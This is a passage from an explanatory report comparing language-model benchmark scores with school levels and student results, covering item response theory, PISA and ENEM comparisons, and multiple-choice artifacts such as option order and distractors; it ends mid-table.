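Models may also be better at recalling facts than at calculating. Primary school tests contain a lot of arithmetic, while later levels add subjects such as history, where a model can often answer from memory. *CK12* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared arts and science subjects in a set of 39,452 Chinese school questions from a private question bank. On questions with one correct option, GPT-4 scored 70.1% in arts and 61.3% in science, and the Chinese model InternLM scored 68.4% in arts and 48.2% in science. *CK12* concludes that models are good at memory and comprehension but weaker at logical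 reasoning.

The evidence for a difference between subjects is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. A biology question may need only a remembered fact, while a question about a Chinese text may need careful inference. The gap also depends on the type of question. On true-or-false questions in the same benchmark, GPT-4 scored slightly higher in science (73.0%) than in arts (70.5%).

Weak arithmetic could still partly explain a low primary school score. In E-EVAL, GPT-4 averaged 71.5% in primary school mathematics and 91.2% in primary school ethics. GPT-4o's results in EduEval also fit this explanation, since it recalled primary school facts better than it solved primary school problems. But GPT-4's score in Chinese fell by almost 33 points between primary and high school, so higher levels can be much harder even without calculation.

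Hou and colleagues suggest a different cause, a shortage of primary school material in the training data. Developers may include little of it because they assume that a model that learns advanced material will pick up the simple material automatically. Hou and colleagues make clear that this is conjecture, because they did not examine the models' training data.

Their results don't fit the simplest version of this idea very well. Qwen-72B averaged about 97% in primary school ethics and 96% in primary school English, which would be surprising if its training data contained little at that level. Its weakest primary school subject by far was mathematics, possibly because its training data had too few elementary mathematics problems or because the model is generally weak at arithmetic. Researchers could test these two explanations on a model with public training data by comparing the number of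 texts for each grade and subject with the model's scores.

The evidence from Kiswahili concerns a general shortage of text in African languages. These languages make up well under one per cent of the identified content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training. The shortage could explain why small models are weak in Kiswahili, but it doesn't show that primary school material is scarcer than high school material within a language.

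Another possibility is that young children's exams require a lot of knowledge that adults rarely write down, such as the fact that a watermelon will not fit in a sandwich bag, an example from Ernest Davis. A question on constitutional law, by contrast, depends mostly on published information.

This idea is plausible but largely untested. The race question is a poor example of it, because countless texts give the length of a minute and Ernie-Bot 4.0 converted the times correctly. The early reading questions are a better example, since adults who read *fedha* fluently have little reason to think about how many consonants its letters represent. However, Lelièvre and colleagues took their questions from curricula, teachers' guides and pupils' books, so somebody had written this knowledge down. The high scores of the leading models show that they know what teachers write for each other and for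 children. To test unwritten knowledge, experts would need to sort questions from every school level by how much everyday experience each question assumes.

### Newer models

No public comparison seems to settle whether the reversal persists in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *M3Kang* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of mathematics problems with and without figures, can be used to study a related question because it compares human-assigned difficulty labels with the results of models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. It covers only mathematics, so it avoids the changing mix of subjects that complicates E-EVAL, but it also can't show whether subjects that rely on recall would make a higher school level look easier.

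The 2026 experiment in which small models played pupils and teachers hints at the usual pattern, in which higher levels are harder. Gemma 4 did somewhat worse on questions beyond its role, which come more often from the higher levels, even before the researchers told it to refuse them. The comparison is rough because the questions within and above a role differ in their mix of levels and subjects.

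The errors behind the 2023 results are less likely in the best current models. A model that answers every mathematics question on a university entrance exam will rarely make a mistake such as putting 92 before 75. But a reversal is hard to detect when scores are near 100%. If a model scored 97% at primary school and 98% at middle school, researchers would need about 2,000 questions at each level for the one-point difference to reach two standard errors. E-EVAL's test set has only 461 primary-school questions.

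## Checking difficulty against student results and answer patterns

An education level shows which pupils a question was written for, but not how many of them can answer it. Exam boards often know this, and some publish average results. *LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) compares such results from Poland with the scores of language models. Its benchmark has almost 19,000 multiple-choice questions from three kinds of national exam: middle school exams (usually taken at age 15), high school exams (taken at 19) and professional exams.

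The table gives average scores on the school exams from 2015 to 2023. The last column averages the scores of Mistral Large, the most accurate model in the study, and three smaller models from the Llama, Bielik and Gemma families.

| Exam | Students (%) | Mistral Large (%) | Four models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior high mathematics | 47.8 | 43.6 | 34.7 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics | 49.6 | 41.6 | 36.3 |
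| Eighth-grade Polish | 61.6 | 61.8 | 59.8 |
| High school mathematics | 32.4 | 43.8 | 35.1 |
| High school biology | 35.7 | 77.2 | 64.8 |
| High school physics | 39.3 | 67.3 | 53.3 |

If IndoMMLU's pass mark of 65% were applied, the average Polish student would fail every exam in the table. Mistral Large would pass high school biology and physics but fail the mathematics exams for pupils four years younger. Its mathematics score was almost the same at both stages, while the students' average was more than 15 points lower in high school.

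The comparison favours the models, because the students' scores cover whole exams, including open questions, while the models answered only questions with fixed options. If the open questions are especially hard at high school, they could account for much of the students' drop in mathematics. But they would not explain why Mistral Large scored about the same on the fixed-option questions at both stages.

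### What "passes primary school" can mean

GPT-3.5 scored 76.3% on IndoMMLU's primary school science questions, above the pass mark. Without pupils' results on the same questions, we can't tell whether this is a good score. GPT-3.5 did far better than a typical child if Indonesian pupils averaged 50%, roughly as Polish pupils did in mathematics, but worse than most pupils if they averaged 90%.

Passing only primary school exams also doesn't place a model below secondary school students. Some teenagers never learned or have forgotten parts of the primary curriculum, so a secondary school student who sat the same exams might score no higher than GPT-3.5 did. IndoMMLU shows that GPT-3.5 answered 76% of these primary school science questions correctly, but we would need evidence from people to conclude that it knows as much science as a primary school graduate.

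Public claims that a model has reached "high-school level" are ambiguous in the same way. They may mean that the model answers most high school exam questions correctly, or that it does as well as a typical high school student. Mistral Large answered fewer than half of the Polish high school mathematics questions correctly but still scored above the student average.

"PhD level" is even vaguer, because people earn a doctorate through years of original research in one field, and no common exam sets the standard. A model might answer specialist questions in physics, biology and chemistry better than most people with a doctorate in any one of them, but that would be weak evidence of whether it could plan and complete a research project.

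### Do students and models struggle with the same exams?

Jassem and colleagues also asked whether models do worse in the years when students do worse. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises.

On the junior high exam, the correlation with students' scores was 0.925 for Mistral Large, −0.127 for the Llama model, −0.444 for Bielik and −0.704 for Gemma. Jassem and colleagues consider the Mistral Large result promising. If more data confirm it, exam boards could test new exams on a model before publication to see whether they are unusually hard or easy.

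The figure is based on only five exams, one for each year from 2015 to 2019. Students and Mistral Large both did best in 2018 and worst in 2019, and those two years account for nearly all of the agreement. From 2015 to 2017, Mistral Large's score rose each year, while the students' average rose by one point and then fell by two. The study reports 20 correlations for different models and exams, 11 of them negative. With so many short series, one correlation above 0.9 could easily be due to chance.

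All four high school correlations were negative, but changes in the mix of subjects may have distorted them. The averages for 2019 and 2020 leave out biology, and those for 2021 to 2023 leave out physics. Models did far better in biology than in mathematics, while students did about equally well in both, so leaving out biology lowers the models' average a lot and the students' very little.

In biology, the students' average score fell from 43% in 2015 to 26% in 2023, while the four models' average rose from 48% to 77%. Jassem and colleagues suggest that the open questions, which the models did not answer, had become harder. The models' scores also vary widely from year to year. Bielik scored 4% in biology in 2015, 66% in 2016 and 87% in 2017, which suggests that very few questions from each year's exam were suitable for the benchmark.

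A simpler use of the models' answers worked better. Jassem and colleagues looked for questions where a model gave the official answer a very low probability, since the answer key might be wrong. For one such question, from a 2018 exam on managing vehicle maintenance, the key described customers in a loyalty programme as "insolvent" when the correct answer was "strategic".

### Student results for each question

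Average results for a whole exam can't show whether students and models miss the same questions. *M3Kang* comes closer to showing this because it has students' results for individual problems. Its problems come from the Kangaroo contest, a multiple-choice mathematics competition for schoolchildren, and fall into eight levels, 0 to 7. The Catalan organisers supplied the 2024 results of more than 68,000 participants aged 10 to 18 on 114 of the problems.

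The contest penalises wrong answers, so students often leave questions blank, whereas the models had to choose one of five options every time. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave each student a fifth of a mark for every blank, the average result of a blind guess.

For the problems in English, the table shows each model's percentile at each level, meaning the share of participants it would have beaten.

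| Level | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | Kimi-Thinking-2506 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7 | 72.4 | 47.3 | 36.8 |
| 1 | 95.7 | 86.0 | 57.5 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 97.6 | 93.6 | 73.8 | 61.8 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 95.3 | 89.4 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.5 | 89.3 |
| 6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 95.4 | 77.0 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 78.1 | 61.8 |

All four models did worst against the youngest participants. GPT-4o would have finished in the bottom half at level 0 and in the top tenth at level 3. A percentile depends partly on the strength of the competition, so these figures alone don't show that the easier levels were harder for models. But accuracy on the full set of problems also tended to rise with level, a reversal similar to those in M3KE and E-EVAL.

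Much of the reversal comes from problems with figures, which are more common at the lower levels. These were harder than text-only problems for the models but easier for the students. On text-only problems, the models' accuracy tended to fall as the level rose, as expected, but on problems with figures, most models did better at higher levels. The researchers looked through the problems with figures and found that those for younger children mainly test what a child can see, while those for older students involve more abstract reasoning, which a model can often do without relying on the picture. Benchmarks without images, such as IndoMMLU, therefore avoid one cause of reversed results, but they also don't test visual perception, a skill most children have.

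Within each level, *M3Kang* also compares the share of students who solved each problem with the models' accuracy on it. Averaged over the eight levels, the correlations were close to zero (−0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.08 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.05 for GPT-4o), which gives little sign that the same problems were hard for students and models. The results for single levels vary widely, from −0.44 to 0.92 for Claude 4 Sonnet, because each level has only about 14 problems.

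The near-zero correlations are consistent with the researchers' conclusion that models and students may reason in fundamentally different ways, but they don't establish it. Problems within one level differ less in difficulty than problems from different levels, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. Diagrams probably weaken the correlation too. A correlation for text-only problems across all eight levels would better test whether the school order of difficulty also holds for models.

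### Item response theory

A percentage score reflects both how able the test-taker is and how hard the questions are. Item response theory separates the two by placing test-takers and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, every test-taker has an ability and every item has a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

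P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability and difficulty are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises towards 100% as items get easier and falls towards 0% as they get harder. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so a difficulty of 0 means nothing by itself.

Suppose a test has four items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. A test-taker with an ability of 0 has these chances:

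| Item difficulty | Calculation | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/(1 + exp(−2)) | 88% |
| −1 | 1/(1 + exp(−1)) | 73% |
| 1 | 1/(1 + exp(1)) | 27% |
| 2 | 1/(1 + exp(2)) | 12% |

The four chances add up to 2, which is the expected number of correct answers. In practice, researchers work backward from a table of right and wrong answers, using a program to find the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. If the difficulties are known, the best estimate of ability is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. A test-taker who gets two of these four items right therefore has an estimated ability of 0.

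This helps compare results from tests of different difficulty. A student who gets half of a hard paper right is more able than one who gets half of an easy paper right, and the model can estimate by how much if the two papers share some questions or test-takers. The same method could check whether school levels reflect difficulty for language models. If senior high questions are harder for them than primary school questions, those questions should have higher estimated difficulties on a scale fitted to language models' answers.

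### Hard questions right, easy questions wrong

In the one-parameter model, the estimate of ability depends on how many items someone gets right, not on which ones. A test-taker who gets only the two easy items right and one who gets only the two hard items right both have an estimated ability of 0.

For someone with an ability of 0, though, the first pattern is roughly 400 times as likely as the second. The chance of the first is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88, or about 41%, and the chance of the second is 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.12, or about 0.1%.

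One odd result on four questions could be a fluke. If a test-taker keeps producing such patterns on a long test, the scale doesn't fit them, and their estimated ability will predict their other answers badly. A score that implies an 88% chance of answering easy items correctly is misleading for someone who regularly gets them wrong. The cause may be an unusual education, answers copied from a neighbour or, for a language model, diagrams it can't read or questions it has seen before. A mistake in the answer key can also produce a surprising result, but it will affect many test-takers at once.

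*GAOKAO-Eval* applied this idea to models' answers on China's 2024 university entrance exam. The researchers rated each question's difficulty, fitted the one-parameter curve to the models' scores and measured the fit with R². An R² of 1 means the curve predicts every score exactly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average score for every question. The result was −0.23, which is worse than predicting the average. Models often earned similar shares of the marks on easy and hard questions.

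Part of the misfit may come from the difficulty ratings, which combine human annotations with Elo ratings instead of using the share of candidates who answered each question correctly. Elo is a rating system from chess, used here to rank questions through pairwise comparisons, some of them made by language models. The ratings agreed closely with expert judgement, with a correlation of up to 0.94, but experts can misjudge what students find hard. The human pattern in the comparison is also a theoretical curve rather than real candidates' answers, so a school class might fit it imperfectly too.

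*GAOKAO-Eval* also proposes a measure of difficulty better suited to models, which is the number of tokens that a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 uses before it answers. The paper reports that this reduces the mismatch. Under this measure, a question that needs a long chain of reasoning counts as hard even if most students know the answer by heart. The measure is convenient because it doesn't need student results, but without them it can't show whether a model's ability resembles a student's.

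### Placing models on the PISA scale

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, uses item response theory. Countries' results typically fall between 350 and 650 points. *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) placed models on this scale so that readers could compare them with students.

Their benchmark has 122 PISA questions that need an image, all from tests of 2012 and earlier. The researchers found official difficulty values for only some of the questions. They used each model's right and wrong answers on those questions to estimate its ability, then converted the estimate into PISA points. For comparison, the table includes the 2012 and 2022 averages for US students.

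| Test-taker | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in English | 576 | 800 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English | 632 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in English | 526 | 718 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, in English | 366 | 429 |
| US students, 2012 | 481 | 498 |
| US students, 2022 | 465 | 504 |

*PISA-Bench* states in its main text that models do worse than students in mathematics, but its own table shows this only for some models, such as the small LLaVA model. The larger models were not behind, and GPT-4o scored about 95 points above the 2012 US average.

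The two scores of 800 are a cap that Haller and colleagues set on the estimate. If a model answers every question correctly, a higher ability always makes its answers more probable, so the estimate would otherwise rise without limit. The next-highest English reading scores for any model are 718 and 656, so a single wrong answer probably lowers the score by about 80 points, which is far too coarse for ranking strong readers.

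The mathematics scores also call for caution. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimated PISA score was 56 points higher than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o answered more of the full benchmark correctly in English (71.0% against 62.9%). The order changed because the PISA estimate uses fewer questions. Haller and colleagues treat the scores as rough signals and warn against taking them as evidence that models match or exceed students on the full assessment. They would have preferred to use the share of students who solved each question, but PISA does not publish it for every released question.

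The conversion also assumes that the official question difficulties, which PISA estimated from students, hold for models. Haller and colleagues found that spatial and geometric reasoning was especially hard for the models, with error rates between 50% and 79%. If geometry is relatively easier for students than for models, a model's PISA score will depend on how many geometry questions are in the set, a problem that adding more questions would not remove.

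### Brazil's university entrance exam

Brazil's ENEM exam makes item response theory part of an ordinary student's result. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) describes how the exam agency uses a three-parameter model and scales the scores to an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The standard formula for such a model is:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

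The parameter c is the chance that someone with very low ability gets the item right, usually by guessing. The parameter a, called discrimination, measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If c is 0.2, a is 1 and the item's difficulty is two units above the test-taker's ability, the chance of a correct answer is about 30%, compared with 12% in the one-parameter model.

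If an ENEM candidate misses easy questions but gets hard ones right, the hard ones add less to the score because the correct answers are more likely to be lucky guesses. Two candidates with the same number of correct answers can therefore receive different scores. The effect is usually small among students, because the share of correct answers explains most of the variation in their scores. It could be larger for language models if they miss easy questions and get hard ones right more often than students do.

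Studies of models on ENEM often use raw accuracy, which hides this. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) compared 20 models with the average results of the more than four million students who took the 2024 exam. All 20 beat the student average in languages, humanities and natural sciences, and the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, fell below it in mathematics. OpenAI's o3 scored 100% in languages and at least 94% in every other area.

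*Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures Within the Framework of Standardized National Exams in Brazil* (2024) looked more closely at whether models resemble students. On 184 questions from the 2022 exam, three models did very well in humanities and reasonably well in languages, but worse in natural sciences and mathematics, where Brazilian students also do worse. The resemblance could easily be superficial, since a student may struggle with physics because of poor teaching, and a language model because it handles text better than calculation. The researchers doubt that the difficulty students experience is the main influence on the models' results, and think it unrealistic to attribute both sets of scores to the same causes.

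A model might also help by predicting how difficult questions are for students. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) asked ten models to rate ENEM questions from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings with difficulties from item response theory. It tested several kinds of prompt, including some that asked the model to consider reading complexity, background knowledge and the quality of the distractors. Good ratings would be useful for school exams that publish no student results. They would still only describe difficulty for students, because a model may be able to predict which questions students find hard without doing worse on those questions itself.

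### Difficulty measured on models

When student results are missing, researchers can measure question difficulty from the models' answers. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2,228 questions based on widely used US science standards. Nine openly available models answered each question three times, and another model marked the answers.

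The nine models averaged 91.8% accuracy on the first attempt at middle school questions and 92.0% at high school questions. Only the two weakest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.3 8B, did worse on the high school questions, by about two points each. Gemma 3 27B did four points better on them.

Schroeder and colleagues called an item trivial if at least 95% of the answers to it were correct. About 69% of the middle school items and 71% of the high school items were trivial. They also calculated each item's discrimination, meaning how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. All 31 high school questions that tested recall of engineering design were trivial, and their average discrimination was zero. Applied questions about space and the Earth's place in it were among the most useful, with an average discrimination of 0.24 at middle school and 0.23 at high school.

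The two levels were almost equally easy for the models, but this doesn't show that US high school science is as easy as middle school science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and answers, and three other models checked them. The researchers removed any question on which those three disagreed, and these may have included some of the hardest. A former science teacher then reviewed 240 questions and found that some did not match the standards. No pupils have taken the test, so "high school" refers only to the standard Claude was asked to write for.

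Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks with the one-parameter model. For most benchmarks, they used answers from 12 language models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and each model answered each item up to 32 times. They then rescaled the difficulties from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest.

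They treat a benchmark as a distribution of questions along this scale. Like the mix of school levels, this distribution affects how large the gap between two models looks. Suppose two models answer 95% of easy questions correctly, but one answers 80% of hard questions correctly and the other 40%. Their scores differ by 4 points on a test with 90% easy questions and by 20 points on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

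Sun and colleagues measured how far each of the 25 benchmarks was from an even spread of difficulty. In 10 of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to be evenly spread. The largest figure, 0.178, was for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. An uneven spread is acceptable if it suits the purpose of the test, as in a primary school exam, which should contain many easy questions.

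Gaps in difficulty between questions can also keep a test from registering progress. In the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, the five largest gaps cover half of the difficulty scale. A model could improve at problems in one of those gaps without gaining a point. Sun and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions to a target difficulty. Adding three new questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by about a third on average.

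The same method would suit a benchmark with school levels. The less the difficulties of primary and senior high questions overlapped, the better the level labels would indicate how difficult a question is for models. The comparison would be fairest within a single subject.

Researchers disagree about how many models such an analysis needs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, considered item response theory infeasible for their own study because it typically needs more than 300 test-takers who answer independently. Sun and colleagues used 12 models and found that the estimates stayed stable when they left out each one in turn. Repeated answers make each model's success rate more precise, but they don't make 12 models as varied as 300 students, and models trained on similar text may share the same weaknesses.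 The difficulty estimates may therefore be stable for these 12 models and still change when a different kind of model is added.

### Does success at one level predict success at the next?

School systems assume that a pupil who can do eighth-grade work has mostly mastered seventh-grade work. Researchers can test this assumption for models by checking whether success on questions at one level makes success at another level more likely. Of two models with the same score at each level, one might pass primary and secondary questions on the same topics, while the other passes primary questions on some topics and secondary questions on unrelated ones.

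Chen and colleagues made this kind of check for four levels of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy: remember, understand, apply and analyse. They wrote scenarios about teaching, diet and caregiving in which somebody ignores expert advice, and turned each into four multiple-choice questions, one for each level. The four questions share a scenario, so the topic stays the same while the level changes.

When a model succeeded at one level, it succeeded at another 87% to 100% of the time, compared with at most 34% when it failed at the first. These percentages probably describe groups of questions rather than single questions. On the teaching questions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 90.4% of the analysis questions correctly but only 69.9% of the recall questions. It could therefore have answered the matching recall question correctly in at most 77% of the scenarios where it got the analysis question right,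 which is below the 87% minimum.

The levels were not in the expected order of difficulty. On teaching, most models did best at analysis, which should be the hardest of the four levels, while on diet they mostly did better at recall. A correlation between a model's results at different levels therefore doesn't show which level is harder. For example, a model's results on primary and senior high school questions could be closely correlated even if it scored higher on the senior high questions.

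Chen and colleagues also looked for results that were unlikely under their statistical model, and described Mixtral-8×7B as an untypical "student" because its results varied so much. Its teaching scores suggest a simpler explanation. With five options per question, it scored between 19.9% and 21.3% at all four levels, close to the 20% expected from guessing, but it averaged 55% on diet and 68% on caregiving. Researchers should check whether such a model understood the questions and gave readable answers before concluding that it has an unusual kind of mind.

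Applying this method to school levels would require questions on the same topic at several stages, such as fractions in grades 4, 6 and 8. Benchmarks built from old exam papers rarely contain questions matched this closely. IndoMMLU's grade-by-grade Indonesian exams are a possible starting point, but researchers would first have to group the questions by skill.

### The case for school labels

These methods measure difficulty more precisely than an education level does, but they need data that benchmark builders often don't have. Collecting the answers of thousands of pupils is slow and expensive, and exam boards may keep the results for individual questions private. The education level is printed on the exam paper, so anyone can check it, and it stays the same when a new model is released.

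People can also understand a grade label without any statistics. A parent has a rough idea of what eighth-grade science involves, but would not know what a difficulty of 0.7 means on a scale fitted to 12 language models. For some decisions, the label is more relevant than the fitted difficulty. A teacher who wants help with eighth-grade chemistry needs to know whether a model answers eighth-grade chemistry questions correctly, even if the model scores lower on them than on eleventh-grade history.

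This is a good argument for keeping the labels as descriptions of content, but it doesn't support the claim that a model that answers questions written for 12-year-olds has the ability of a 12-year-old. That claim requires results from 12-year-olds on the same questions. Trying out a random sample of a few hundred items in ordinary classrooms would cost far less than testing a whole benchmark. Publishing the share of pupils who got each item right would let readers compare a model with children as well as with a pass mark.

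## What multiple-choice questions leave out

Nearly all the scores in the previous sections come from multiple-choice questions. School exams also require pupils to write essays, draw graphs, show their working and sometimes carry out an experiment. Benchmark builders mostly leave these tasks out because they are hard to mark. The answer options in the questions they keep can also change a model's score.

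### Why researchers use options

The multiple-choice format goes back to a reading test that the American educator Frederick Kelly devised in 1914 (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, 2025). Its great advantage is easy marking. A pupil explaining in their own words what happens to the particles in melting iron might write that they speed up, gain energy or break away from their fixed positions, and the marker has to decide which of these deserves the mark. With four options, the marker only compares a letter with the answer key.

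Using multiple-choice questions in a benchmark saves a lot of marking. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), people took more than a minute on average to mark each written answer that models gave to difficult questions. At one minute each, marking written answers from 24 models to every question in IndoMMLU would take one person about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work.

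Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise a right answer, which is a different task from producing one. People rarely ask chatbots to do the former. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate that at most 7.2% of requests to ChatGPT involve judging or comparing existing answers. Most users want an answer, an explanation or a piece of writing.

### Changing the order of the options

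A pupil who knows the answer will find it wherever it appears in the list. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested whether this is true of models. They used 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. They rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position. The table shows each model's accuracy with the options in their original order, and the share of questions on which its answer changed at least once.

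| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU answers changed (%) | ARC accuracy (%) | ARC answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 94.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 95.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

Llama gave the same answer in every order of the answer options on only about 45% of the MMLU questions, yet it scored 59%. At least 14 points of its score therefore came from questions it would have answered differently with the options in some other order. For GPT-4.1 mini, the minimum is about two points.

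These changes can cancel out in an overall score, because a model may lose a mark on one question and gain one on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more than a fifth of the MMLU questions, but its accuracy was almost the same whether the correct option came first, second, third or last. The changes matter more when researchers compare models with pupils question by question, because a model that gets a question right with the options in one order and wrong in another has no single result to compare with the pupils'.

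Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber note that some models choose a different answer when the option labels change from A, B and C to P, Q and R.

When the options were reordered, all four models changed their answers less often on ARC's grade-school questions than on MMLU, and they also scored higher on ARC. A model is less likely to change an answer it gives with high confidence, so the order of the options probably matters more at higher school levels. This evidence is indirect, because MMLU and ARC also differ in subject and source.

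### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

In 2019, Clark and colleagues trained a version of one of Aristo's language models on the answer options alone. It chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did slightly better on twelfth-grade questions, possibly because their longer options contained more hidden patterns.

Newer models do much better without any special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models only the answer options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 chose the correct answer for 55.7% of the ARC questions. ARC includes the fourth- and eighth-grade New York exams that Aristo took.

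Some of these successes came from superficial clues. One question was about which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, correctly picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

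Other successes required real knowledge. The researchers read 180 samples of the models' written reasoning on ARC and found that the models often tried to work out the missing question. When a model chose correctly, the question it guessed matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. In an example from an earlier study, *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), a model reconstructed a question about why people who work with electrical equipment wear rubber-soled shoes.

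Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that when a model answers correctly without seeing the question, this isn't always a flaw in the model or the test. This is reasonable, since a pupil who half remembers a topic uses the options in much the same way. But they can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training. Even if a model hadn't, working out the missing question from the options is not the skill that the teacher set out to test.

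Their results also suggest that answer options affect scores more at some education levels than at others. On ARC and MMLU, models scored far higher when given the question and the options than when given only the options. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R scored about the same with or without the question when they answered without reasoning first. Much of their graduate-level score may therefore have come from the options.

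If something similar happens across school levels, answer options will raise scores most at the levels where a model knows least. Like blind guessing, this would make the decline from primary school to university entrance look smaller than it is.

### Ruling out weak distractors

A multiple-choice question is easier when its wrong options, called distractors, are easy to rule out, because each one eliminated improves the odds of guessing correctly. School testers check how many people choose each distractor. According to *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a common guideline is that every distractor should attract about 5% of test-takers, except on very easy questions that more than 90% answer correctly. Benchmark builders who collect questions from the web rarely have the data to apply this guideline.

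Researchers can test how much a model relies on elimination by replacing the correct answer with "none of the above". A test-taker who just picks the least bad option will then choose a distractor instead of noticing that the correct answer is missing. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), this change lowered models' accuracy from about 63.2% to 28.5%.

*None of the Others* (2025) used the same method on MMLU and on Spanish university entrance questions. Models lost between 10% and 92.5% of their original accuracy, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than 85%. An 85% loss would reduce a score of 60% to 9%, far below chance.

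*None of the Others* takes scores below chance as a sign that models rely almost entirely on memory. But a model that guessed at random would still score 25%, so something must have steered these models away from the new option. The paper suggests that they had learned in training that such options are rarely correct. If so, part of the drop reflects this habit rather than missing knowledge. Further training can partly correct the habit, since it raised accuracy on the altered questions to 57.7% in the other study.

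Later reasoning models were also affected. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave models the option "No other option is correct". A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose this option 58% of the time when it was correct, and avoided it 94% of the time when the right answer was listed. The model was clearly not choosing the option at random, but it often chose a wrong answer when the right one was missing.

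### Negated questions in IndoMMLU

Indonesian exams often use negation to make questions harder, for example by asking which of four statements is *not* true. Koto and colleagues searched IndoMMLU for *kecuali* (except), *yang bukan* and *yang tidak* (both meaning "which is not"), and found such phrases in about 10% of the Indonesian language questions and a similar share of the social science questions. The table shows accuracy for GPT-3.5 and two of the strongest open models they tested.

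| Model | Indonesian, negated (%) | Indonesian, other (%) | Social science, negated (%) | Social science, other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 63.0 |
| mT0-xxl | 47.9 | 53.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 39.3 | 50.1 | 43.3 | 48.2 |

GPT-3.5 scored 4.7 points lower on negated questions in Indonesian but 3.2 points higher on them in social science. There were only about 320 negated questions in Indonesian, so the 4.7-point gap is about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. BLOOMZ's gap of almost 11 points is probably real.

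Koto and colleagues write that mT0-xxl also did worse on negated questions in social science, but their table shows it did about a point better.

The search was approximate too. Of the 100 results the researchers read, only 85 contained negation. They also didn't compare questions from the same grade. If negated questions are more common in the later grades, which have harder texts, negation could seem to make questions harder when the texts are the cause.

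These results show that negation was a problem for BLOOMZ in Indonesian, but they don't settle whether it was for GPT-3.5, and they provide little evidence about current models. Some negated exam questions also depend on the multiple-choice format. For example, "Which of these is not a mammal?" makes no sense without a list.

### Do the higher levels lose more?

Clark and colleagues' estimates for New York's science exams, which list four types of question, don't support the simple expectation that text-only multiple-choice benchmarks leave out more of the exam in the later school years. The expectation is based on older pupils writing longer essays, proving theorems and doing more laboratory work.

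| Type of question | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no diagram | 45% | 25% | 40% |
| Multiple choice, with diagram | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Written answer, no diagram | 5% | 5% | 15% |
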